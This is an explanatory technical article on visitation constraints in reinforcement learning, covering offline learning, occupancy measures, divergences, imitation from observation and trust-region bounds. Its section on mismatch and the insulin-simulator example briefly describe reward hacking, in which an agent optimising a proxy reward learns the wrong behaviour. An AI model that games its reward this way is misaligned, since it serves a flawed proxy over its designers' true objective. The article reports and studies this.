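# State, State-Action and Transition Visitation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning

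## Learning from recorded data and what a policy visits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A visitation constraint penalises or forbids a gap between the situations the agent's learned behaviour would lead to and those in earlier data. Researchers measure this gap over states, state-action pairs, or transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows). They use these constraints mainly when an agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded data, but also to keep online training near earlier data and to stop an agent from exploiting flaws in its reward.

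### The setting

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities, called the environment's dynamics, depend only on the current state and action. The first state comes from a starting distribution $d_0$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For a walking robot, the state might be its joint angles and speeds, and the action a set of motor torques.

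A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The expected return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Q-values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation: the Q-value today equals the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected Q-value at the next step. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm built on this rule, moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

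$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The target contains the estimate that the algorithm is still learning. This use of one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns without acting, using a dataset of recorded steps $(s,a,r,s')$ that a behaviour policy $\beta$ (or a mixture of policies) collected. Medical treatment histories are a typical case, because hospitals would not let a partly trained policy experiment on patients. Many older algorithms are "off-policy", meaning that they can learn from data that other policies collected, but they usually keep collecting new data as they train. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes offline learning as answering counterfactual questions. To outperform the behaviour policy, the learner must act differently from the recorded behaviour, so it has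 to estimate what would have happened under different actions.

### Why unconstrained learning fails

Training fits the Q-function, usually a neural network, to its targets at the recorded state-action pairs. The network also returns values for other pairs, but these are guesses because no target constrains them. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that networks are prone to overconfidence there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error and attributed it to three causes. The data may lack a pair altogether. They may contain too few samples of what follows it, so that the recorded frequencies of next states differ from the true probabilities. Training also gives most weight to pairs that are common in the data, which may not be the pairs the new policy uses.

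Even if the network's value estimates for untried actions are not too high on average, the maximum in the target selects the ones that are too high. Suppose ten untried actions in some state are all truly worth 0, and the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten estimates will then average about 1.5.

Bootstrapping carries the error backwards. Suppose the best action at $s'$ is worth 1, but an untried action there has an estimate of 5. If transitions are deterministic, a recorded pair that leads to $s'$ now gets a target that is too high by $4\gamma$. The pair before it is off by $4\gamma^2$, and so on for as long as the route through $s'$ looks best. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the excess is still about 2.4 fifty steps back, at pairs that the data may cover very well.

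Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this into a recursion. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the total error of the Q-estimate after $k$ rounds, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the error that round $k$ adds by failing to fit its own target. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

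If the fitting error were at most $\delta$ everywhere, the total error could reach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. There is no reason to expect a small fitting error at state-action pairs outside the data, because training never reduces the error there. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The Q-values were hugely positive while the actual returns were negative, and adding samples did not close the gap.

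An agent that can act can correct an overestimated value by trying the action and receiving less reward than estimated. Fujimoto and colleagues isolated this effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm and the same stream of data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. A third agent, trained on a million steps from an expert, soon drifted to actions the expert never took and failed to learn. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also found that standard algorithms did worse on Atari games than the policy that had collected the data.

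Like these older experiments, *SMAC* (2026) identifies errors in value estimates as the main obstacle for offline methods. It sorts most remedies into three kinds: training the policy to choose actions like those in the data, keeping unseen actions out of the targets, and lowering Q-values at unseen state-action pairs.

All three act on the choice of action, but a policy can also fail because of the states it reaches. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result that doesn't involve Q-values. A learner is given the optimal action for every recorded state and copies those labels with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on states like the recorded ones. Over $H$ steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can instead collect labels in the states its own policy visits, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. For $H = 100$ and $\epsilon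 = 0.01$, that is 1 mistake instead of 100. The extra factor of $H$ arises because one mistake can take the policy into a state unlike any in the data, where the error rate no longer applies, and the policy may stay in such states for the rest of the run. This is a worst case, and the agent will make fewer mistakes in an environment that lets it recover.

Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that "a policy should induce a similar state-action visitation to the batch", where the batch is the dataset. Making this precise requires a measure of what a policy visits.

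### Visitation distributions

Start from $d_0$ and follow $\pi$ under the dynamics $T$. Let $P_t(s)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$, $P_t(s,a)$ the probability that it is there and takes action $a$, and $P_t(s,a,s')$ the probability that $s'$ then follows as well. Adding these up over time, with later steps discounted, gives

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t P_t(s)$$

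$$\mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t P_t(s,a)$$

$$\rho(s,a,s') = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t P_t(s,a,s')$$

These are the state, state-action and transition visitation distributions; many papers call them occupancy measures. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes each sum to 1. If a run continues after each step with probability $\gamma$ and stops otherwise, $d(s)$ is the probability that it stops in $s$.

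Some work, including that of Kumar and colleagues and *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), omits the factor $1-\gamma$. The visitations then sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the absolute difference between two of them is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large.

The return is an average over $\mu$. Writing out the expectation and exchanging the order of the sums gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t P_t(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

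So for a given reward function, a policy's return depends on the policy only through $\mu$. $\mu$ also determines the policy wherever $d(s)$ is positive, since summing $\mu(s,a)$ over actions gives $d(s)$, and $\pi(a\mid s) = \mu(s,a)/d(s)$.

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is one that a policy could produce. A valid $\mu$ must satisfy the Bellman flow equation at every state $s$:

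$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{u,b}\mu(u,b)\,T(s\mid u,b).$$

The left side is the total visitation of $s$. On the right, the first term is what enters at the start of a run, and the second is what flows in from every preceding state $u$ and action $b$. Conversely, any distribution that satisfies the equation is the visitation of some policy. *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2023) sets out this result and extends the equation to transitions by multiplying both sides by $\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$.

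The flow equation is linear, so when states and actions are finite, the valid distributions form a convex polytope (a flat-sided solid), and maximising return over it is a linear program (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025, *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*). If several policies collected data in one environment from the same starting distribution, the weighted average of their visitations is also the visitation of some single policy, because the set of valid distributions is convex. A mixed dataset can therefore be treated, without much loss, as if one behaviour policy had collected it.

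A car starts on a road and, with probability $w$ at each step, swerves into a ditch and stays there. The flow equation for the road is $d(\text{road}) = (1-\gamma) + \gamma(1-w)\,d(\text{road})$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy with $w = 0.001$ has 9% of its visitation in the ditch, and a policy with $w = 0.01$ has 50%. The two policies' action probabilities on the road differ by less than one percentage point.

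### Measuring the gap

Let $p$ be the policy's visitation distribution and $q$ the data's, over states, pairs or transitions. Three divergences recur:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_z |p(z)-q(z)|$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z \frac{(p(z)-q(z))^2}{q(z)}$$

The total variation, Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences are all f-divergences. Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, write an f-divergence as the average over $q$ of a convex function $f$ of the density ratio $x = p(z)/q(z)$. The function $f(x)$ is $\tfrac12|x-1|$ for total variation, $x\log x$ for KL and $(x-1)^2$ for chi-squared.

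The three divergences differ in how heavily they penalize a policy for making rare events common. When the data come from the careful driver, the total variation between the two drivers' state distributions is 0.41, KL is 0.55 and chi-squared is 2.02. If the careful driver never swerves, the ditch has probability zero in the data. Total variation then rises only to 0.50, while KL and chi-squared become infinite. As the ditch's probability $q$ in the data approaches zero, chi-squared grows in proportion to $1/q$, while KL grows only in proportion to $\log(1/q)$.

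A limit on KL or chi-squared therefore bars the policy from visiting anything absent from the data, however briefly. A limit on total variation allows such visits up to a fixed share of the total. The order of the arguments also matters. In the same example, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is only 0.69, because in that direction KL becomes infinite only if the data contain something the policy never visits. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that when two distributions barely overlap, KL may be undefined or dominated by a few regions where one density is near zero. Their survey covers an alternative, optimal transport, which measures the gap between distributions by how far probability would have to move to close it.

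Papers also differ in whether they include the factor of $\tfrac12$ in total variation. With it, the distance ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same event. The range is 0 to 2 without it, and the constants in theorems change accordingly, so a reader has to check which version each paper uses before comparing their bounds.

### Four kinds of mismatch

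Recorded data can differ from what a policy encounters in use for several reasons, and a constraint that handles one may not help with another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which part of the interaction changed: the starting distribution, the way observations arise from states, the implementation of the policy (for instance, reduced numerical precision), the dynamics or the reward.

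In ordinary offline learning, the learned policy differs from the one that collected the data, and their scheme does not count this as a shift. The environment is unchanged, so the data remain a fair sample of what each recorded action does, but the learned policy goes where the data are sparse.

Recorded data can be misleading when the dynamics have changed. *OMPO* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from a change of policy: in a given state, a different policy leads to different actions, whereas different dynamics lead to different next states after the same action. A robot that trained in simulation and then walks on a real floor faces both changes. Sampling error is a separate problem, since a small dataset will give inaccurate transition probabilities even if the environment has not changed.

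The reward may be wrong. In the taxonomy, a reward shift means that the same transition earns a different reward after some change. Reward hacking can occur without any change over time, because the designers may be optimising a proxy reward that only approximated their true objective from the beginning. The policy can then learn the wrong thing even if the recorded states and transitions are entirely accurate.

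Finally, perturbations at deployment, such as a shove, a faulty sensor or an unusual starting position, can take the agent outside the recorded data even if its policy is identical to the behaviour policy. The taxonomy places an unusual start under the starting distribution, a sensor fault under observations, and a shove in mid-run under changes in dynamics.

The distinctions affect measured performance. Wibowo and colleagues cite benchmark results for one standard algorithm trained on HalfCheetah without noise, then tested with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Noise in the observations cut its return by 84%, and noise in the actions cut it by 34%. Equal standard deviations do not make the two disturbances equally severe, so these results do not show which is more harmful in general. But an engineer who had tested only action noise would have badly misjudged the effect of observation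 noise.

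## How the three constraints relate

The probability of a transition is the product of three probabilities: being in a state, choosing an action there, and moving to a particular next state. The difference between a policy's transitions and the data's therefore splits into three parts, and each constraint limits a different combination of them.

### Splitting the gap

Write $d_\pi$, $\mu_\pi$ and $\rho_\pi$ for the learned policy's visitation distributions, and $d_\beta$, $\mu_\beta$ and $\rho_\beta$ for the data's. The data may come from an environment with different dynamics, so let $T_\beta$ be the transition probabilities there and $T$ those where the learned policy runs. Then

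$$\rho_\pi(s,a,s') = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a), \qquad \rho_\beta(s,a,s') = d_\beta(s)\,\beta(a\mid s)\,T_\beta(s'\mid s,a).$$

The density ratio $\rho_\pi/\rho_\beta$ is a product of three ratios, so its logarithm is a sum of three logarithms. Averaging that sum over $\rho_\pi$ gives the chain rule for KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_\beta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_\beta)}_{\text{state term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|\beta(\cdot\mid s))\big]}_{\text{action term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(T(\cdot\mid s,a)\|T_\beta(\cdot\mid s,a))\big]}_{\text{dynamics term}}$$

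The same calculation without $s'$ shows that $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta)$ is the state term plus the action term. *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Givchi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) writes this divergence as a penalty on shifted states plus the average shift of the policy.

None of the terms can be negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_\beta) \le \mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta) \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_\beta).$$

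A policy that satisfies a transition constraint with limit $\epsilon$ also satisfies the state-action and state constraints with the same limit, but the reverse need not hold. The same is true for total variation and chi-squared, because both are f-divergences, and merging outcomes (here, by summing over next states or actions) never increases an f-divergence.

If the dynamics are the same, $T$ and $T_\beta$ cancel, so the density ratio for a transition equals the density ratio for its state-action pair. Every f-divergence then has the same value over transitions as over state-action pairs. The two constraints therefore allow the same policies, although one may be easier to estimate than the other.

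Since $\mu$ determines the policy in every visited state, a state-action constraint also limits the policy's choices in individual states. For a KL limit of $\epsilon$, the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|\beta(\cdot\mid s)) \le \frac{\epsilon}{d_\pi(s)}$$

at every visited state. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is a tight limit of 0.02 in a state that takes up half the policy's visitation, but a loose one of 10 in a state that takes up a thousandth.

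### Small action gaps and large state gaps

The action term can be tiny while the state term is large. For example, an environment could have a safe state $S$, like the road in the earlier example, and an absorbing state $B$, like the ditch, which the agent can never leave. Every run starts in $S$, where the agent can stay or move to $B$. The base policy leaves $S$ with probability 0.001 per step and a new policy leaves with probability 0.05. Both policies make the same choices in $B$, and $\gamma = 0.99$.

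For a leaving probability $w$, the flow equation gives $d(S) = (1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma(1-w))$. The share of visitation in $B$ is therefore 0.090 under the base policy and 0.832 under the new one. The state term is

$$0.168\log\frac{0.168}{0.910} + 0.832\log\frac{0.832}{0.090} \approx 1.57.$$

The policies' choices differ only in $S$, where the KL divergence between them is

$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.001} + 0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.148.$$

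The new policy spends only 0.168 of its discounted time in $S$, so the action term is $0.168 \times 0.148 \approx 0.025$. The state-action KL is the sum of the state and action terms, 1.59, and more than 98% of it comes from the state term.

| Divergence | Action gap, averaged over the new policy's states | State gap | State-action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.008 | 0.742 | 0.749 |
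| KL | 0.025 | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| Chi-squared | 0.40 | 6.71 | 6.79 |

All three divergences show the same pattern, but only for KL do the action and state gaps add up exactly to the state-action gap.

The action term is small partly because the new policy soon leaves the only state where the two policies disagree. A policy that left $S$ at the first step would spend 99% of its discounted time in $B$, yet its action term would be only 0.069, against a state term of 2.33. No other leaving probability gives a larger action term, so a penalty that puts a small weight on this term would always be small. Many offline methods average the action gap over the recorded states instead, since they can sample those. For the original pair of policies, that average is 0.135, which is still less than a tenth of the state term.

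Irreversibility and a long horizon both widen the difference between the state and action terms. If the agent returned from $B$ to $S$ with probability 0.5 at each step, the same two policies would have a state term of 0.26 and an action term of 0.13. If $B$ stays absorbing but $\gamma$ falls to 0.9, the terms are 0.85 and 0.10. At $\gamma = 0$, the state term is zero because only the starting state counts and the policy doesn't affect it. An action constraint limits the state gap, but the limit loosens as the effective horizon grows. Trust-region arguments start from this relationship.

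Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. They compared a base policy for giving insulin with one whose training reward put weight on the cost of insulin. The second policy tended to give only slightly less insulin at each step, but typical glucose levels under it were far outside the healthy range.

*General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) calls such cases "doorway" scenarios, because a single action determines which part of the environment the agent sees. In the paper's illustration, two policies had similar actions, but one of them never reached the other side of the doorway. The paper also gives an example of the opposite error, in which two policies behaved identically everywhere they could go, but comparing their actions over a fixed set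 of states showed a large difference because the set included states neither policy could reach. The action term in the chain rule avoids this error, since unreachable states have zero weight in $d_\pi$.

### What a state constraint leaves free

A state constraint limits the state term and places no direct limit on the action term. By the flow equation, a policy affects its state visitation only through the overall probability of moving from one state to another,

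$$K_\pi(s'\mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

A policy can therefore change its actions without affecting the constraint if $K_\pi$ stays the same. It can even change $K_\pi$, as long as the total flow into each state stays the same.

In the extreme case, actions have no effect on the next state, so every policy has the same $K_\pi$ and therefore the same state visitation. Wei (2026), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, uses this case to prove that no positive lower bound on the distance between two state visitations can depend only on how much the policies differ. Wei's example has two policies that differ only in one visited state, where one takes the first of two actions with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4. Their action distributions there differ by 0.5 in total variation and about 0.55 in KL,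 but their state visitations are identical.

Few real tasks consist entirely of actions with interchangeable effects, but many contain some, and the argument applies to those. A lower bound would require the further assumption that different actions lead to distinguishably different next states. Without this assumption, a small state divergence is not evidence that two policies choose similar actions.

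Policies can also share a state visitation even when their actions have different effects. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, give the example of two agents that move around a ring at the same speed, one clockwise and the other counterclockwise. If each starts at a random point on the ring, both visit every point equally often. The divergence between their state visitations is zero, but they never take the same action, so the total variation between their state-action visitations is 1, the largest possible value.

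Adding a limit on how often the policy uses each action overall generally does not close this gap. Givchi and colleagues study such penalties and note that they are weaker than keeping the policies close in every state. Suppose the environment alternates between two states whatever the agent does, and the base policy always goes left in one and right in the other. A policy that swaps the two choices visits each state exactly as often as the base policy and uses each action about as often, but it takes the opposite action at every step.

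How much this freedom matters depends on the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, the return is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r(s)$, so all policies with the same state visitation have the same return. If the reward also depends on the action, for example because it penalizes the energy a motor uses, policies with the same state visitation can have very different returns.

In offline learning, a state constraint permits an action that is absent from the data if it leads to familiar states, but the learner cannot check where it leads without a model of the dynamics or some assumption about them. A KL limit on state-action visitation rules the action out.

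### Pairs of successive states

Some recordings contain states but no actions. Video is the usual example, and researchers who train agents to imitate an expert from video often compare pairs of successive states. The visitation distribution over these pairs is

$$\nu(s,s') = \sum_a \rho(s,a,s').$$

The terminology is easy to confuse because *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls $\nu$ the "state transition occupancy measure" and reserves "joint" for the triple $(s,a,s')$. Pairs of consecutive states do distinguish the two agents on the ring, since one moves from each point to its right-hand neighbour and the other to its left-hand neighbour. Torabi, Warnell and Stone compared pairs in their imitation algorithm for this reason.

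Pairs still omit which action caused the move. The inverse dynamics of a policy give the probability of each action once both states are known:

$$I_\pi(a\mid s,s') = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,b)}.$$

Since $\rho_\pi(s,a,s') = \nu_\pi(s,s')\,I_\pi(a\mid s,s')$, the chain rule also splits the transition KL into a part for the pairs and a part for the actions behind them. With identical dynamics the transition KL equals the state-action KL, which gives the result that Yang and colleagues proved:

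$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(\nu_\pi\|\nu_\beta) + \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\nu_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(I_\pi(\cdot\mid s,s')\|I_\beta(\cdot\mid s,s'))\big].$$

In imitation learning, $\beta$ is the expert. The last term, called inverse dynamics disagreement, is the mismatch a learner ignores when it matches pairs of successive states instead of state-action pairs. It is zero if the dynamics are injective, meaning that only one action can produce any given transition. Matching successive states is then as strict as matching states and actions.

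In an unchanged environment, a constraint on successive states is thus at least as strict as a state constraint and at most as strict as a state-action constraint. This order may not hold if the dynamics change. For example, if an agent on the ring has a single action, "move", and a new environment reverses the direction of that action, the state-action visitation stays the same but the pairs of successive states are completely different.

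Injectivity often fails. Yang and colleagues mention robotic hands with more joints than a task needs, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) points out that in such environments no learner can remove the disagreement without knowing the expert's actions.

A three-state loop shows why. An expert cycles from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to $s_3$ and back to $s_1$. Two actions, $a_0$ and $a_2$, both lead from $s_1$ to $s_2$ with certainty, and the expert always uses $a_2$. A learner that sees only the states has no reason to prefer either action, so it may well choose each half the time. It then matches the expert's visitation of pairs of consecutive states exactly, but its state-action visitation differs from the expert's by about 0.17 in total variation when runs start in $s_1$ and $\gamma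 = 0.99$. The KL divergence from learner to expert is infinite because the expert never uses $a_0$.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) acknowledge that several policies can share the same pair visitation, but consider this acceptable because they aim to reproduce the expert's effect on the environment. Yang and colleagues argue that the gap should not be ignored, since rewards in many tasks depend on actions as well as states. In the loop, the learner does as well as the expert if $a_0$ and $a_2$ earn the same reward, and worse if $a_0$ wastes energy.

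To reduce the disagreement, Yang and colleagues match pairs and also reward the learner for spreading its visits widely over states and actions. They show that, once the pairs match, spreading visits this way lowers an upper bound on the disagreement. On seven simulated control tasks, their method outperformed other methods that learn without expert actions. It still cannot identify which of two interchangeable actions the expert chose.

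The ordering of the constraints also has a practical use. Zhu, Dai and colleagues wanted to match an expert's pairs while reusing old data, with visitations $\nu_R$ and $\mu_R$, that other policies had collected. Writing $\nu_E$ for the expert's pairs, they showed that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu_\pi\|\nu_E) \le \mathbb{E}_{\nu_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\nu_R(s,s')}{\nu_E(s,s')}\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_R).$$

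The inequality holds because, in the same environment, a divergence over pairs of states is never larger than the divergence over states and actions. The bound needs no expert actions because the comparison with the expert uses only states, and the comparison involving actions uses the old data, which record them. The 2025 survey *Learning from Observation* describes a similar division in LobsDICE, an offline method that matches the expert's successive states and adds a state-action penalty to keep the learner within the recorded data.

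## The trust-region argument

Trust-region methods improve a policy through many small updates. Before each update, the agent collects a batch of data with its current policy, which is the behaviour policy $\beta$ for that batch. To choose the next policy, the algorithm has to predict from this data how well another policy $\pi$ would do. The trust region is the neighbourhood of $\beta$ in which such predictions are reliable. Their error depends on how far the state visitation of $\pi$ is from that of $\beta$.

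### Predicting a new policy's return

The advantage $A^\beta(s,a) = Q^\beta(s,a) - V^\beta(s)$ is the gain from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\beta$, compared with following $\beta$ throughout. Averaged over $\beta$'s own actions, it is zero in every state. Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 that the difference between two policies' returns is an average of advantages:

$$J(\pi) - J(\beta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^\beta(s,a)\big].$$

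This is the performance difference lemma. To prove it, we add up the discounted advantages as the agent follows $\pi$. The advantage at step $t$ is on average $r_t + \gamma V^\beta(s_{t+1}) - V^\beta(s_t)$. The value of $s_{t+1}$ appears with a plus sign at step $t$ and, with the same discount, a minus sign at step $t+1$, so these terms cancel. Only the discounted rewards and $-V^\beta(s_0)$ remain, and their averages are $J(\pi)$ and $-J(\beta)$.

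The lemma is exact, but it averages over the states that $\pi$ visits, and the agent has only visited $\beta$'s. Estimating $d_\pi$ for every candidate policy would be far too expensive. Kakade and Langford therefore optimised a surrogate that keeps the old policy's state distribution:

$$L_\beta(\pi) = J(\beta) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\beta,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^\beta(s,a)\big].$$

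The batch is enough to estimate the surrogate, because weighting each recorded action by $\pi(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)$ turns an average over the old policy's actions into one over the new policy's. At $\pi=\beta$ the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return, so it gives the right direction for a very small update.

For a larger update, let $g(s)$ be the average of $A^\beta(s,a)$ over $\pi$'s actions in state $s$, and let $g_{\max}$ be its largest absolute value. Subtracting the surrogate from the lemma gives

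$$J(\pi) - L_\beta(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(d_\pi(s)-d_\beta(s)\big)\,g(s),$$

and therefore

$$\big|J(\pi) - L_\beta(\pi)\big| \le \frac{2\,g_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(d_\pi,d_\beta).$$

*Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization* (Touati et al., 2020) gives the same bound without the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$, because it multiplies returns by $1-\gamma$ and defines total variation without the factor $\tfrac12$.

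The two-state example from the previous section shows how the surrogate can fail. The old policy leaves the safe state $S$ with probability 0.001 per step and the new one with probability 0.05, the agent can never leave $B$, and $\gamma=0.99$. We add a choice in $B$ that affects only the reward, and assume that the new policy's actions have an average advantage of $0.1$ in $S$ and $-0.1$ in $B$. Training a neural network could easily produce this gain in $S$ and loss in $B$, since the network shares parameters between states and the batch contains ten times as much data from $S$ as from $B$.

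The surrogate weights the two states by 0.910 and 0.090 and predicts that the return will rise by 8.2. Under the new policy's weights, 0.168 and 0.832, the return falls by 6.6. The error of 14.8 equals the bound, $2\times0.1\times100\times0.742$, so the bound would not hold in general with a smaller constant.

### The price of limiting actions instead

An algorithm cannot measure $d_\pi$ without running $\pi$, but it can compute both policies' action probabilities at any recorded state. A further inequality converts one distance into the other. Let $K_\pi d$ be the distribution of states one step after $d$ under policy $\pi$. Subtracting the flow equations of the two policies gives

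$$d_\pi - d_\beta = \gamma K_\pi(d_\pi - d_\beta) + \gamma(K_\pi - K_\beta)\,d_\beta.$$

The term with $K_\pi(d_\pi-d_\beta)$ carries the existing gap forward by one step, which cannot enlarge it. The term with $(K_\pi-K_\beta)d_\beta$ is the new gap that different actions create, and it is at most the average action distance over the old policy's states. Taking total variation on both sides and solving for the state distance gives

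$$\mathrm{TV}(d_\pi,d_\beta) \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\beta}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\beta(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 99. It arises because an action distance covers a single step, while a state visitation accumulates the effects of all earlier steps. Combining the two inequalities gives the usual trust-region guarantee:

$$J(\pi) \ge L_\beta(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma\,g_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\beta}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\beta(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

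In the original two-state example, where both policies make the same choices in $B$, the average action distance is $0.910\times0.049$. The bound on the state distance is then $99\times0.910\times0.049\approx4.4$, while the true distance is 0.74. The bound is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. With the advantages above, it would allow an error of at least 88 in the predicted return, but the maximum total variation of 1 already limits the error to 20.

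In this example, the bound is too large by a factor of exactly $1/d_\pi(S)$. The policies disagree only in $S$, and the bound weights that disagreement by how often the old policy visits $S$, even though the new policy soon leaves it. The factor is only 1.1 when the new policy is almost identical to the old one, but 6 when the new policy leaves with probability 0.05, so the bound is nearly tight for tiny updates and loose for large ones.

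$g_{\max}$ also shrinks as the policies approach each other, because the advantage averages to zero under $\beta$. It is at most twice the largest advantage times the largest action distance in any state. The penalty therefore shrinks with the square of the action distance, while the surrogate's gain shrinks only linearly. If some direction of change raises the surrogate, a small enough step in that direction must raise the true return.

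### Algorithms that limit actions

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, Conservative Policy Iteration, finds the policy that maximises the surrogate and mixes a small share $\alpha$ of it into the old policy. This changes the action probabilities by at most $\alpha$ in any state, and therefore changes the state visitation by at most $\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is informative only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.01.

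*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach from mixtures to general stochastic policies, including neural networks. Its algorithm, TRPO, maximises the surrogate subject to a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities, averaged over the old policy's states. The KL limit also restricts total variation through Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separates TRPO's idealised procedure, which has a proof of steady improvement, from the practical algorithm, which adds several approximations, including replacing the largest divergence in any state with the average.

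Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, narrowed this gap between theory and practice by proving a bound that uses an average divergence. They wanted it for tasks in which an agent must respect safety limits throughout training, such as a robot moving near people. The guarantee above has their form. It also shows how much a policy can lose in one update. The old policy always satisfies the limit, so the best surrogate value is at least $J(\beta)$, and the return can fall by at most

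$$\frac{\gamma\,g_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $g_{\max}=0.1$, the bound is 140. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous at these settings.

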